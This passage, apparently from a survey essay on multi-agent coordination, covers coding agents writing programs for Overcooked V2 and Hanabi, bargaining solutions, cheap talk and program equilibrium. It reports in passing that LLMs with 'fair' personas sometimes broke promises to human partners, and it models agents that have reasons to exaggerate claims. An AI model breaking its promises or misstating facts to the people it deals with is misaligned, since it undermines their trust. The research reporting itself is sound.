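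Conversations between two weaker agents went better when o3 wrote just the opening message. Bringing in o3 later helped less, especially after a long exchange between the weaker agents. Mixed pairs generally did no better than the stronger model paired with itself, but some did worse than the weaker model paired with itself. For example, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each did better with a copy of itself than with the other.

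These models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. Based on these results, developers can still take the easy precaution of having the stronger agent begin by stating how it will refer to things.

### Agents that write and test a program

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, got much better results by having coding agents write programs to play the games. A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running code. Each agent received the rules of a game and had up to two hours to write its program. It could test the program only against itself, but its instructions explained that the final version would play with independently written partners. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

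The researchers ran each model six times, with differently worded instructions and no access to the internet or to the other runs. They then paired the programs and had each pair play 1,024 games.

One test was Overcooked V2, a game in which two cooks fetch ingredients, fill a pot and deliver the finished dish. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The recipe changes, and only one cook can see it. In some kitchens, that cook can give up 5 points to press a button that shows the recipe to both. In the "Demo Cook" kitchens, it can start the dish so that its partner sees which ingredient goes into the pot. In the "test-time" kitchens, it has only arbitrary signals, such as objects placed on a counter, and the pair must work out their meaning during the game.

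The table gives average scores for two of the six kitchens.

| Method | Demo Cook Simple: with itself | Demo Cook Simple: across runs | Test-time Simple: with itself | Test-time Simple: across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play training | 172 | 36 | 145 | −81 |
| Other-Play | 149 | 47 | 121 | −3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77 | 85 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 207 | 174 | 180 | 155 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 198 | 197 | 172 | 168 |
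| GPT-6 Astra | 198 | 191 | 161 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 196 | 174 | 172 |

Self-play training produced agents that cooked well but could not work with agents from another training run. Programs written by the strongest models performed almost as well with new partners. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, did poorly in both kitchens, so coordinating this well seems to require a very capable model.

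Some of the programs resemble the universal user in the theory of goal-oriented communication, which tries another interpretation whenever it senses a failure. In one program by Claude Fable 5.1, the informed cook changes its signal if the pot stays empty for 20 steps or if its partner starts on the wrong dish. A program by GPT-6 Astra adapts in both roles. As the sender, it remembers which ingredient each signal led its partner to use, and as the cook, it treats a change of signal partway through a dish as a correction.

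Programs from models made by different companies also worked together. In every Overcooked V2 kitchen and version of Yokai tested, these mixed pairs scored higher than the best earlier method did across its own runs. The pairing of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 generally did best. Some other pairings scored lower than their programs did when paired with copies of themselves.

In the card game Yokai, players secretly look at face-down cards and move them to group them by colour, without talking. A player can learn something about a card from where their partner moves it. In a nine-card version where players must remember what they have seen, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 across runs and GPT-6 Astra's averaged 6.5. Human pairs averaged 5.7, though over only 25 games, and Other-Play scored zero.

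### Hanabi with and without written conventions

In Hanabi, players see every hand except their own and try to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, which players can recover by discarding cards. The game ends with a score of zero after three wrong plays.

Experienced players agree on conventions that let hints carry more information. Under the H-group conventions, which many people use online, a player normally discards the oldest card that has received no hint, so a hint of "5" on that card means "keep this". Chirra and colleagues gave some of the coding agents a written guide to the basic H-group conventions, then tested the programs with a bot that follows those conventions and with bots trained on games between people.

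| Player | With itself | Across runs | With bots trained on human games | With the H-group bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a large entropy bonus | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, fourth level | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with the guide | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Network guided by Fable's program | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

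The first row shows that the usual test of zero-shot coordination, which pairs agents from separate runs of the same training method, can mislead. These agents worked together almost perfectly, yet they scored only 4.4 with a competent partner that used human conventions. Agreement across runs shows that a method produces the same habits each time, but strangers may have quite different ones.

With the guide, Claude Fable 5.1's programs came close to the 21.1 that the H-group bot scores with a copy of itself, and GPT-6 Astra's programs improved from 12.1 to 20.0. But the guide slightly lowered Fable's score with the bots trained on human games, so following a convention helps most when the partner follows it too.

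The programs were still weaker than trained networks at Hanabi itself, perhaps because code that tracks what a long series of hints implies is hard to write. Chirra and colleagues combined the two approaches by training a network through self-play with a small penalty for departing from the program's choices. The resulting network was nearly as strong as the best networks and cooperated better with both kinds of bot. Partners who share a guide have, strictly speaking, agreed on their conventions in advance, but two companies could exchange a few pages of English far more easily than they could train their agents together.

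### Why two studies reached opposite conclusions

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports that models fail to coordinate with strangers even in tiny games, but Chirra and colleagues found that they succeed in much larger ones. The same Oxford group ran both studies and told the models in each to prepare for unfamiliar partners.

Newer models account for part of the difference. Chirra and colleagues repeated the older procedure, in which a model writes one program without testing it. GPT-6 Astra's untested programs still beat the best earlier training method in nine of ten environments. In Demo Cook Simple, untested programs averaged 56 across runs for GPT-5.6 Luna, 88 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 151 for GPT-6 Astra.

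Testing and revision raised those scores to 85, 174 and 191. The revised programs coordinated better than the untested ones in 25 of 30 comparisons across three models and ten environments.

The task also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both studies, and its programs did well in the kitchens, but it rarely removed the wall in Cat and Dog, where it chose its move directly instead of writing a program. A game of Overcooked V2 lasts for hundreds of steps, and each delivery shows the cooks whether they have understood each other, whereas Bob gets only one guess in Cat and Dog.

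Testing a program against itself could mislead an agent in Cat and Dog. Any private code scores 10 in self-play and the safe strategy scores 5, so the agent would have to reject its highest-scoring program to choose the safe one. Chirra and colleagues' instructions warned that the highest self-play score might not identify the best program. When they asked for the highest self-play score instead, the stronger models wrote programs that lost more points with partners from other runs. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 on Cat and Dog, so it is unclear whether they would choose the safe strategy.

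Partners may also coordinate because they learned from much the same text. In one of the tiny games, programs written by different models averaged 9.5 out of 10 because nearly all of them matched letters to numbers in alphabetical order. An agent that had not learned from such text would have had no reason to do the same.

Memory of the particular kitchens seems less important. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six, although the Claude models questioned could name them all, and no model could draw one exactly. In two new kitchens that the researchers designed, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 64 and 75 across runs, compared with 31 and 36 for self-play training.

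General knowledge is harder to rule out. The models could recall most of the H-group conventions when the researchers asked about them, which may be why Claude Fable 5.1 did fairly well with the H-group bot before it had the guide. This knowledge is useful in practice because agents from different companies will often share it, but it will help less with a partner whose habits come from somewhere else.

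## How can agents divide a gain when they disagree about what is fair?

The two cooks in Overcooked V2 earned the same points, so neither had a reason to prefer one signal to another. Agents that buy, sell or share equipment for different companies usually face a mixed-motive game, like the choice between Luigi's and Fabio's, and they can lose the whole gain while arguing over how to divide it.

### The bargaining problem

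In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) described bargaining situations with a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains a pair of payoffs for every agreement the parties could reach, including agreements to toss a coin between other agreements. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs they get if bargaining fails. An agreement needs everyone's consent, so any party can bring about disagreement alone, as Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*.

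Suppose company A wants its trucks to use company B's loading bay as part of a partnership, and each company sends an agent to negotiate. A's payoff *x* runs from 0 for no use of the bay to 1 for unlimited use. The partnership is worth 1 to B, but delays from unlimited use would reduce B's payoff by 0.3, so B's payoff *y* is at most 1 − 0.3*x*. If the agents don't agree, there is no partnership and both companies get 0.

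A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one of the feasible agreements. It can be a forecast of what rational bargainers will do or a statement of what a fair arbitrator would recommend. Nash meant his solution as a forecast. He assumed that the parties are equally skilled at bargaining and that each fully knows the other's preferences.

### The Nash solution

The Nash solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point (*d*₁, *d*₂):

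(*x* − *d*₁)(*y* − *d*₂)

For the loading bay, the Nash product is *x*(1 − 0.3*x*), which rises until *x* reaches 1. The Nash solution therefore gives A unlimited use, with payoffs of (1, 0.70).

Nash did not start from the product. He started from four conditions on a reasonable solution:

1. No other feasible agreement is better for both parties.
2. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same payoff.
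3. Changing the units of either party's payoff does not change the agreement.
4. If some of the other agreements become unavailable, the parties keep the agreement they would have chosen before.

He proved that only the product rule meets all four conditions. The proof begins by rescaling the payoffs so that the agreement with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible pair can add up to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a pair would raise the product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetrical region whose edge is the line *x* + *y* = 2. In that region, the first two conditions allow only (1, 1). The fourth condition ensures that removing the extra points does not change the choice, and the third allows the payoffs to be converted back to their original units.

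Nash gives an example in which Bill and Jack barter nine small goods without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. Each man's utility scale is arbitrary, so these numbers don't show that Bill benefits more than Jack.

Attitudes to risk affect the outcome. Kıbrıs considers a country that is negotiating to join the European Union and wants to keep a high tariff on European goods. If both sides' payoffs change in proportion to the tariff, the Nash solution sets it at half the maximum. If the country's payoff is instead the square root of the tariff, which makes the country averse to risk, the tariff falls to a third of the maximum. An agent whose developer made it cautious would get worse terms for the same reason.

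### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Economists have long argued about Nash's fourth condition. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) keeps the first three conditions and replaces the fourth with the requirement that neither party end up worse off if more agreements become possible and each party's best possible payoff stays the same. These four conditions also lead to a single solution.

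The resulting rule gives both parties the same fraction of their best feasible gain. In the loading-bay problem, each party's best gain is 1, so the rule makes their gains equal. Solving *x* = 1 − 0.3*x* gives about (0.77, 0.77), so A gets a little over three-quarters of the use it wanted.

Small changes to the example show what each side dislikes about the other rule. Suppose B's board forbids any deal that pays B more than 0.8. The Nash solution stays at (1, 0.70). But B's best possible payoff is now 0.8, which moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about (0.91, 0.73), so B gets less even though neither rule had picked any of the forbidden deals.

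The Nash solution is also odd, in that a party can lose by making better agreements possible. Suppose the most generous workable deal for A had at first been (0.75, 0.775), and B's payoff fell steeply beyond it, reaching 0 at *x* = 1. The Nash solution would have been that deal. If B then repaired its own bay and made the original set of agreements possible, the Nash solution would move to (1, 0.70), and B would lose 0.075. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, both parties would gain slightly.

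### No common measure of value

Neither solution depends on the units in which the parties measure their payoffs. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists them alongside two rules that do depend on the units. The utilitarian rule picks the largest total payoff, and the egalitarian rule makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. The table shows A's use of the bay under each rule, first in the original units and then with B's agent reporting its payoffs in dollars, at 200 dollars to the unit.

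| Rule | A's use, original units | A's use, B reports in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1 | 1 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Egalitarian | 0.77 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | 1 | 0 |

The utilitarian rule now recommends no use instead of unlimited use, even though nothing about the companies or the bay has changed. Two people can sometimes judge roughly how much a deal matters to the other, but agents from different developers may have internal scores with no common unit, and each could choose its scale to get a better deal. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions require only each party's own comparisons among agreements, including gambles over those agreements.

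### Taking turns to make offers

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied the process of bargaining instead of conditions on its result. Two players divide a pie. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round of delay multiplies each player's payoff by that player's *discount factor* (*δ*₁ or *δ*₂), a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 for a patient player.

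A rational player accepts an offer if rejecting it and waiting would be no better, so the first player offers just that much. Working this through for both players gives the first player a share of

(1 − *δ*₂) / (1 − *δ*₁*δ*₂)

and the other accepts at once. If both discount factors are 0.9, the first player gets about 53%. If the second player's falls to 0.8, the first player's share rises to 71%. Delay can instead cost each player a fixed amount per round. The player with the lower cost then gets the whole pie when it makes the first offer.

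*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connected this process to Nash's rule. Players may want to settle because they are impatient or because the talks might break down. In both cases, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the motive to settle becomes very weak. With discount factors of 0.9 in the loading-bay problem, A would open by proposing unlimited use and B would accept 0.70. If B went first, it would offer A 0.90 and keep 0.73. With discount factors of 0.99, B would open by offering A about 0.99 and keeping about 0.70.

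This gives some reason to expect patient, rational agents to reach the Nash solution. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, had already derived it both from a model of negotiation and from conditions that a solution should meet. But the players have to accept the bargaining procedure, and refusing an offer has to mean only that the bargaining continues. People do not always behave this way. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* found that fairness, rationality and learning all affected the outcome, and its results fitted a model in which players tend to refuse unequal offers.

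### Two fair demands that cannot both be met

Now suppose the two agents each make one final demand. A's developer chose the Nash solution and B's developer chose the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so A demands 1 and B demands 0.77. If A gets 1, B can get at most 0.70, so there is no agreement and both get nothing.

| | B demands its Nash share, 0.70 | B demands its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
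| A demands its Nash share, 1 | 1, 0.70 | 0, 0 |
| A demands its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, 0.77 | 0.77, 0.70 | 0.77, 0.77 |

Each agent asks for exactly what a well-known standard of fairness would give it, so neither is greedy or incompetent. Either would have reached a deal with a copy of itself. They would also reach a deal if each followed the standard that favours the other, but they would leave some of the gain unclaimed.

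How much each agent should demand depends on what it expects the other to demand. A should demand 1 only if it is more than 77% sure that B will ask for no more than 0.70. B should demand 0.77 only if it is more than 91% sure that A will ask for no more than 0.77. Two agents that know nothing about each other would therefore do better to make their lower demands, which would give A 0.77 and B 0.70.

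Stastny and colleagues call this kind of clash *normative disagreement*. In their version of the restaurant game, meeting at one place gives the players (4, 1) and meeting at the other gives them (2, 2). The first is best under the utilitarian rule and the second under the egalitarian rule, while a coin toss between them gives the largest product of expected payoffs. Standards of fairness do exclude some outcomes. For example, no impartial rule would rank (1, 11) above (15, 10). And when the game is symmetrical, as with Luigi's and Fabio's, a fair coin toss satisfies every impartial rule, if the players can use one. The disagreement arises in asymmetrical problems where several reasonable answers remain.

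They then trained agents on four games and paired agents from separate training runs. Agents generally cooperated with new partners in the two games that had a single obvious way to cooperate. The other two games were asymmetrical bargaining problems. In these, agents with the same standard of fairness did slightly worse with new partners than with the ones they had trained with, and agents with different standards did much worse. In one game, agents that punished cheating mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. Some agents had no explicit standard, but separate runs of the same algorithm still settled on different outcomes.

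### Would capable agents really get stuck?

Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that greater intelligence would not be enough to prevent such failures, and that with powerful systems they could be catastrophic. The argument can be set out in five premises:

1. Several agreements are better for both parties than none, but the parties rank them differently.
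2. Reasonable standards of fairness pick different agreements.
3. Agents from different developers may adopt different standards.
4. An agent may refuse an offer that falls short of its standard, even if refusing costs it something.
5. The agents may not resolve the difference before they lose the chance of a deal.

The loading-bay problem shows that the first two can hold together. For the third, Torges points to people from different cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or rejects the proposal, with rejection leaving both with nothing. Average offers were usually 42 to 48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25 to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Studies of people from different cultures playing together mostly found less cooperation, but distrust of strangers could explain this just as well as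 different standards of fairness. Language models have learned from much of the same writing, so their standards may be more alike than those of the fifteen societies. A later section covers how the models bargain in practice.

The fourth premise needs defending because B gets nothing if it refuses a final offer that leaves it with 0.70. Torges replies that an agent known to accept anything invites bad offers, so a developer may commit it to a minimum in advance, or it may learn to refuse low offers in training. This matters more for A than for B. If A accepted anything, it could end up with no use of the bay, because B's best deal is (0, 1). B would still get 0.70 from any sensible A, only 0.07 less than its own standard gives, so it has a weak reason to hold firm in this deal and would need a further reason, such as its reputation in later ones. The next section considers when such commitments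 are credible, along with safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain without leaving any party worse off.

The agents could compromise by tossing a coin between the two standards' answers. This would give average payoffs of about (0.88, 0.73), far better for both than no deal. But if agents always met halfway, developers would have a reason to give them more extreme standards. For example, if B insisted on (0, 1), meeting A halfway would give (0.5, 0.85), which is better for B. To prevent this, the agents would need to agree on which standards deserve a compromise.

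Agents that meet repeatedly could instead learn to adapt to each other's standards. Stastny and colleagues built *norm-adaptive* agents, which keep a list of standards they accept. If the partner seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again from its list, and it punishes only real cheating. In the repeated version of the asymmetrical restaurant game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. The drawback is that an agent that accepts two standards will end up following the one preferred by a partner that accepts only one. In these experiments, the agents also knew each other's payoffs, and the researchers wrote the lists by hand.

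Repetition also gives an agent a reason to hold out. If A and B negotiate afresh every day for 100 days, A would profit from holding out for up to 23 days without a deal if B then gave way for the rest, while B would profit from holding out for up to 8 days. If both knew this, B would probably give way first, but two agents that each expected the other to give way tomorrow could both go without a deal for a long time. Rasmusen describes a model in which the party with the larger share has less incentive to be tough, because it would lose more from a breakdown, and the result is an even split.

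The agents could also choose a common rule before they discuss the bay. Torges objects that they would have to bargain over the rule too, since A would propose Nash and B would propose Kalai-Smorodinsky. They could disagree again about a rule for choosing rules, and the same problem arises at every further level.

This objection is strongest when the parties know which rule favours them. Suppose the two companies expect many deals like this one, and each expects to be in A's position half the time. The Nash rule would then give each company an average of 0.85 per deal, and Kalai-Smorodinsky would give 0.77, so both would prefer Nash. A company that expected always to be in B's position would still have a reason to refuse the Nash rule. Torges makes the related point that developers may find it easier to agree now than their systems will later, because the developers do not yet know whom each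 rule will benefit.

Agents can also fix a rule by choosing an arbitrator. Yildiz's *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration* analyses a case in which two parties make offers one after the other. If neither accepts the other's offer, an arbitrator must choose one of the two using Nash's rule. Rational parties settle immediately, on the same terms they would reach in Rubinstein's model, where they can alternate offers indefinitely. Such an arbitrator therefore lets agents set a short deadline without favouring either side, provided that both accept the use of Nash's rule.

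Torges also considers whether agents could reason together about which conditions a fair solution should meet. They could, but only if training happens to favour agents that reason this way. The dispute over Nash's fourth condition suggests that intelligent people can understand both sides and still disagree. The argument therefore seems to show that competence does not guarantee agreement, but it does not establish how often agents would fail to agree. Compromise, repetition and early agreement on a rule would each make failure less likely.

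### Simulating the negotiation

People rarely negotiate aloud over who goes through a door first. In *How could we make a social robot?*, Chater (2023) proposes that they use *virtual bargaining*, in which each person imagines what the two would agree to if they had time to discuss it, then acts on that agreement. If both imagine the same agreement, they don't need to exchange messages.

Chater describes an experiment with three boxes, each hiding either a banana, which earns both players points, or a scorpion, which loses them points. One player knows what is in each box and can communicate only by placing a token on a box. When both players know that there is one banana, the informed player puts the token on the banana's box. When both know that there are two bananas and one scorpion, the informed player usually puts it on the scorpion's box, and the partner opens the other two. The token's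 meaning reverses even though the players have random, anonymous partners and never discuss it. The reversal is much less common when the partner does not know that there are two bananas.

Both players in this game want the same boxes opened, so they can easily imagine the same agreement. But at the loading bay, A's agent would simulate a negotiation that ends at the Nash solution and B's agent one that ends at Kalai-Smorodinsky, so they would make the same incompatible demands as before. Chater recognises that virtual bargaining needs a theory of how real bargaining ends, and that both parties have to apply it in the same way.

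The agents must also use only facts and reasoning that they share, just as the robot with a heat camera had to ignore which box was warmest if its partner could not detect heat. Chater expects this to be harder for AI systems than for people, who have similar biology and upbringing. Shared training text helps language models, but an agent still has to judge how much it has in common with a particular partner.

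Even real bargaining is difficult when each side knows only its own valuation. Chater cites a theorem by the economists Myerson and Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller of a single item in this position. In general, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that they will trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, without an outside subsidy. An agent that simulates the negotiation faces the same uncertainty and cannot ask questions.

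### When the parties describe outcomes differently

Nash's third condition solves the problem of different units, but two agents that both use the Nash solution can still make incompatible demands if they disagree about which payoffs are possible. Suppose that B's program counts wear on the bay's floor, for which A's program has no category. A calculates B's payoff as 1 − 0.3*x*, whereas B calculates it as 1 − 0.6*x*. A therefore demands unlimited use, which it thinks leaves B with 0.70. B calculates that unlimited use would leave it with 0.40, and that the fair agreement gives A 0.83 and B 0.50.

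A misunderstanding about the disagreement point has a similar effect. If B could earn 0.5 by renting the bay to another tenant, the Nash solution would become (0.83, 0.75). A's agent may not recognise this alternative to the partnership, and would then see B's demand for 0.75 as greed. B also has a reason to exaggerate what the tenant would pay, so B's explanation may not convince A.

Each agent could easily mistake such a clash for a dispute over fairness, but changing its standard of fairness would not help. In Stastny and colleagues' experiments, an agent could recognise its partner's standard because both had the same correct description of the game. Without a shared, correct description, the agents would first have to compare what they think each agreement involves, for example by trying limited use of the bay for a week and inspecting the floor.

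Alternating offers require less shared vocabulary than calculating the Nash solution. The agents need to identify the same proposal and recognise "yes" and "no", and each can judge the proposal by its own measure. But an agent whose proposal is rejected cannot tell from the rejection whether the other side finds the proposal unfair, hopes for a better one or has misunderstood it.

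## When can a message or a promise be believed?

B's agent at the loading bay had a reason to exaggerate what another tenant would pay, and a shared language would not help A's agent decide whether to believe that claim.

### How much a biased adviser can say

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know, but whose interests differ from the receiver's. Suppose a maintenance company's agent inspects a factory's machines and learns what fraction *m* of a truckload of spare parts they need. Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The factory's agent can't inspect the machines, so it listens to the maintenance agent and then orders an amount *y*. In the simplest version of the model, the losses are:

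- for the factory, (*y* − *m*)²
- for the maintenance company, (*y* − *m* − *b*)²

The factory wants to order exactly what it needs. The maintenance company earns a commission, so it wants the order to be larger than that by *b*, its bias. The messages are cheap talk.

Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the factory's agent believes any number it hears. If the machines need 0.5, the maintenance agent will report 0.6. The factory's agent can anticipate this and subtract 0.1, but then the maintenance agent will add another 0.1, and so on. Exact numbers therefore cannot have a stable meaning.

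A vaguer code can. Suppose the maintenance agent says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at *t*. The factory orders the average need in each case, which is *t*/2 after "low" and (1 + *t*)/2 after "high". The code is stable if the maintenance agent is indifferent between the two words when the need is exactly *t*. Its preferred order is then *t* + *b*, which must lie halfway between the two possible orders:

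*t* + *b* = ½[*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], so *t* = ½ − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the dividing line is at 0.3 and the factory orders either 0.15 or 0.65. If the machines need 0.25, the maintenance agent wants an order of 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the agent truthfully says "low".

A code with *N* messages is stable only if the bias *b* is small enough that 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. Three messages require a bias below 1/12, so with a bias of 0.1 the agents can use at most two. Once the bias reaches 1/4, the maintenance agent would always say "high" and the factory would learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model the sender reveals, in effect, only which interval the truth lies in.

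Even if the two agents shared all of English and a perfect system of measurement, they would still have only two usable messages. The conflict of interest also hurts the side that exaggerates. With two messages, the average loss is about 0.031 for the factory and 0.041 for the maintenance company. If the maintenance agent could bind itself to report the exact figure, these losses would fall to 0 and 0.01.

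*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie, as when the receiver can check the evidence. Suppose the maintenance agent can forward a sensor reading that nobody can forge. It will certainly forward a reading that shows a very high need. The factory will then take silence to mean that the need is not very high, which gives the agent a reason to forward the next highest readings too. The same reasoning applies to each lower level of need, so the agent ends up forwarding almost all its readings.

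### Bargaining with symbols that mean nothing

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested whether agents with conflicting interests would develop a language from scratch. Two neural networks had to split a set of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with at most five of each. Each network had its own private values for the items. They took turns for 4 to 10 rounds, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If the rounds ran out first, both got nothing.

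The agents had two possible channels. One carried proposals, which had a fixed meaning and bound the sender if the partner accepted. The other carried strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start and did not commit the sender to anything. When only the symbol channel was open, the agents still made proposals, but the partner had to accept or reject them without seeing them.

Some agents were self-interested, and others were *prosocial*, meaning that each received the sum of both agents' rewards. The table shows their joint reward as a fraction of the maximum.

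| Agents | No channel | Symbols only | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Self-interested agents used proposals well. They opened with ambitious demands, then made concessions, and each ended up with more than half of the value it could have had. But they gained nothing from the symbols. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, while they tried to take all the items.

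Prosocial agents developed a code. The second agent used it to describe its values, and the first worked out the best division. When the researchers trained another network to read the messages, it identified 81% of the second agent's values, compared with 25% for self-interested agents and 20% by chance.

This fits the theory, but there are reasons for caution. The prosocial agents scored 0.95 with no communication at all, so their language added little. They also did worse with both channels than with symbols alone, although they could have ignored the proposals. Cao and colleagues blame this on difficulties in training, and similar difficulties may have held back the self-interested agents. Those agents also had no memory of earlier games, so they could not punish a liar. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes a similar negative result for self-interested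 agents in another kind of game.

Even shared goals did not guarantee a common code. In another experiment, one prosocial agent learned to talk with several prosocial partners and used symbols differently with each. The correlations between these uses ranged only from about −0.2 to 0.3.

### Phrases with a fixed meaning

In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) had people and an algorithm called S# play repeated games. In some games, players could send messages before each round using a language given to them in advance, a menu of 19 phrases that included proposals, threats and praise.

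S# chooses from a set of ready-made strategies, each with its own messages, so its messages reflect what it plans to do. It also favours strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal. In the final study, with 66 people and three games, talking doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both when people played each other and when they played S#. Pairs of S# players did better than pairs of people, partly because many people broke their promises, while S# usually kept its own.

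Like Cao and colleagues' self-interested agents, these players had conflicting interests, but talking helped these players. Their phrases already had meanings, and they met the same partner again, so a broken promise had consequences. The two studies differ in both respects, so we can't tell from them which mattered more.

Promises can be useful even if they are sometimes broken. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment in which 1,152 people played games with language models. People cooperated with models that had a "fair" persona about as often as with other people, even though those models sometimes broke their promises. They cooperated less with models that had selfish or unconditionally cooperative personas.

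### Changing what a broken promise costs

The *prisoner's dilemma* is the standard example of a promise that nobody should believe. Each player can cooperate or defect:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. A promise to cooperate doesn't change these payoffs. Even if A can bind itself to cooperate, B will still defect and get 3. As *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out, no commitment by one player alone leads to mutual cooperation here. The commitment has to depend on what the other player does.

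Repeating the game can supply that condition. Suppose that after each round there is an 80% chance of another, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. A player that keeps cooperating expects 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points in total. One that defects at once gets 3, then 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 7. With these payoffs, cooperation is stable whenever the chance of another round is at least 1/2.

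*Reputation* extends this to players who keep changing partners, as long as each can see how a new partner has behaved. The record may need to show more than a list of actions, because a new partner would want to know whether a past defection was cheating or a punishment for cheating.

A *mediator* is a trusted third party that acts for any player who delegates to it. It could announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate and, if only one does, defect for that player. If A delegates, B gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself.

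A *contract* changes the payoffs directly. If a player that defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 1.5, then defecting against a cooperator earns 1.5 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 1.5 instead of 0. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does. But somebody has to enforce the payment, and both players have to value what is paid.

### Programs that read each other's code

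Software can make a conditional promise in a way people can't, by letting the other side read the program that will carry it out. In a *program equilibrium*, each player submits a program that reads the other's code before acting, and neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

In the simplest example, a program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies get 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this cooperation is fragile. Adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does. Two developers who wrote the same idea in different code would get no benefit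 from it.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a sturdier program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates only if it finds one, so other programs can't exploit it.

When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for the other. A result in logic, Löb's theorem, resolves this:

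1. Let *P* be the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If there is a short enough proof of *P*, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true.
3. The programs' logical system can prove step 2.
4. Löb's theorem says that a system which can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*.

The proof therefore exists, and with a large enough limit on its length both programs find it and cooperate.

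Few real agents can inspect each other this fully. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated programs that received only partial information about their opponents, and found that more transparency led to more cooperation.

A language model is far too large for this kind of proof, but it can write a short program to act for it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models can read such programs by having them predict whether each of 239 strategies would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. This test is fairly easy, since a program meant to deceive could behave well with that partner and badly with others. A model reading the code also needs assurance that the same code will run.

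### The race to commit first

A player can also use a commitment to bully the other. In the game of *Chicken*, two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Suppose each gets 3 if both swerve and loses 9 if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has committed to dare, so the other does best to swerve.

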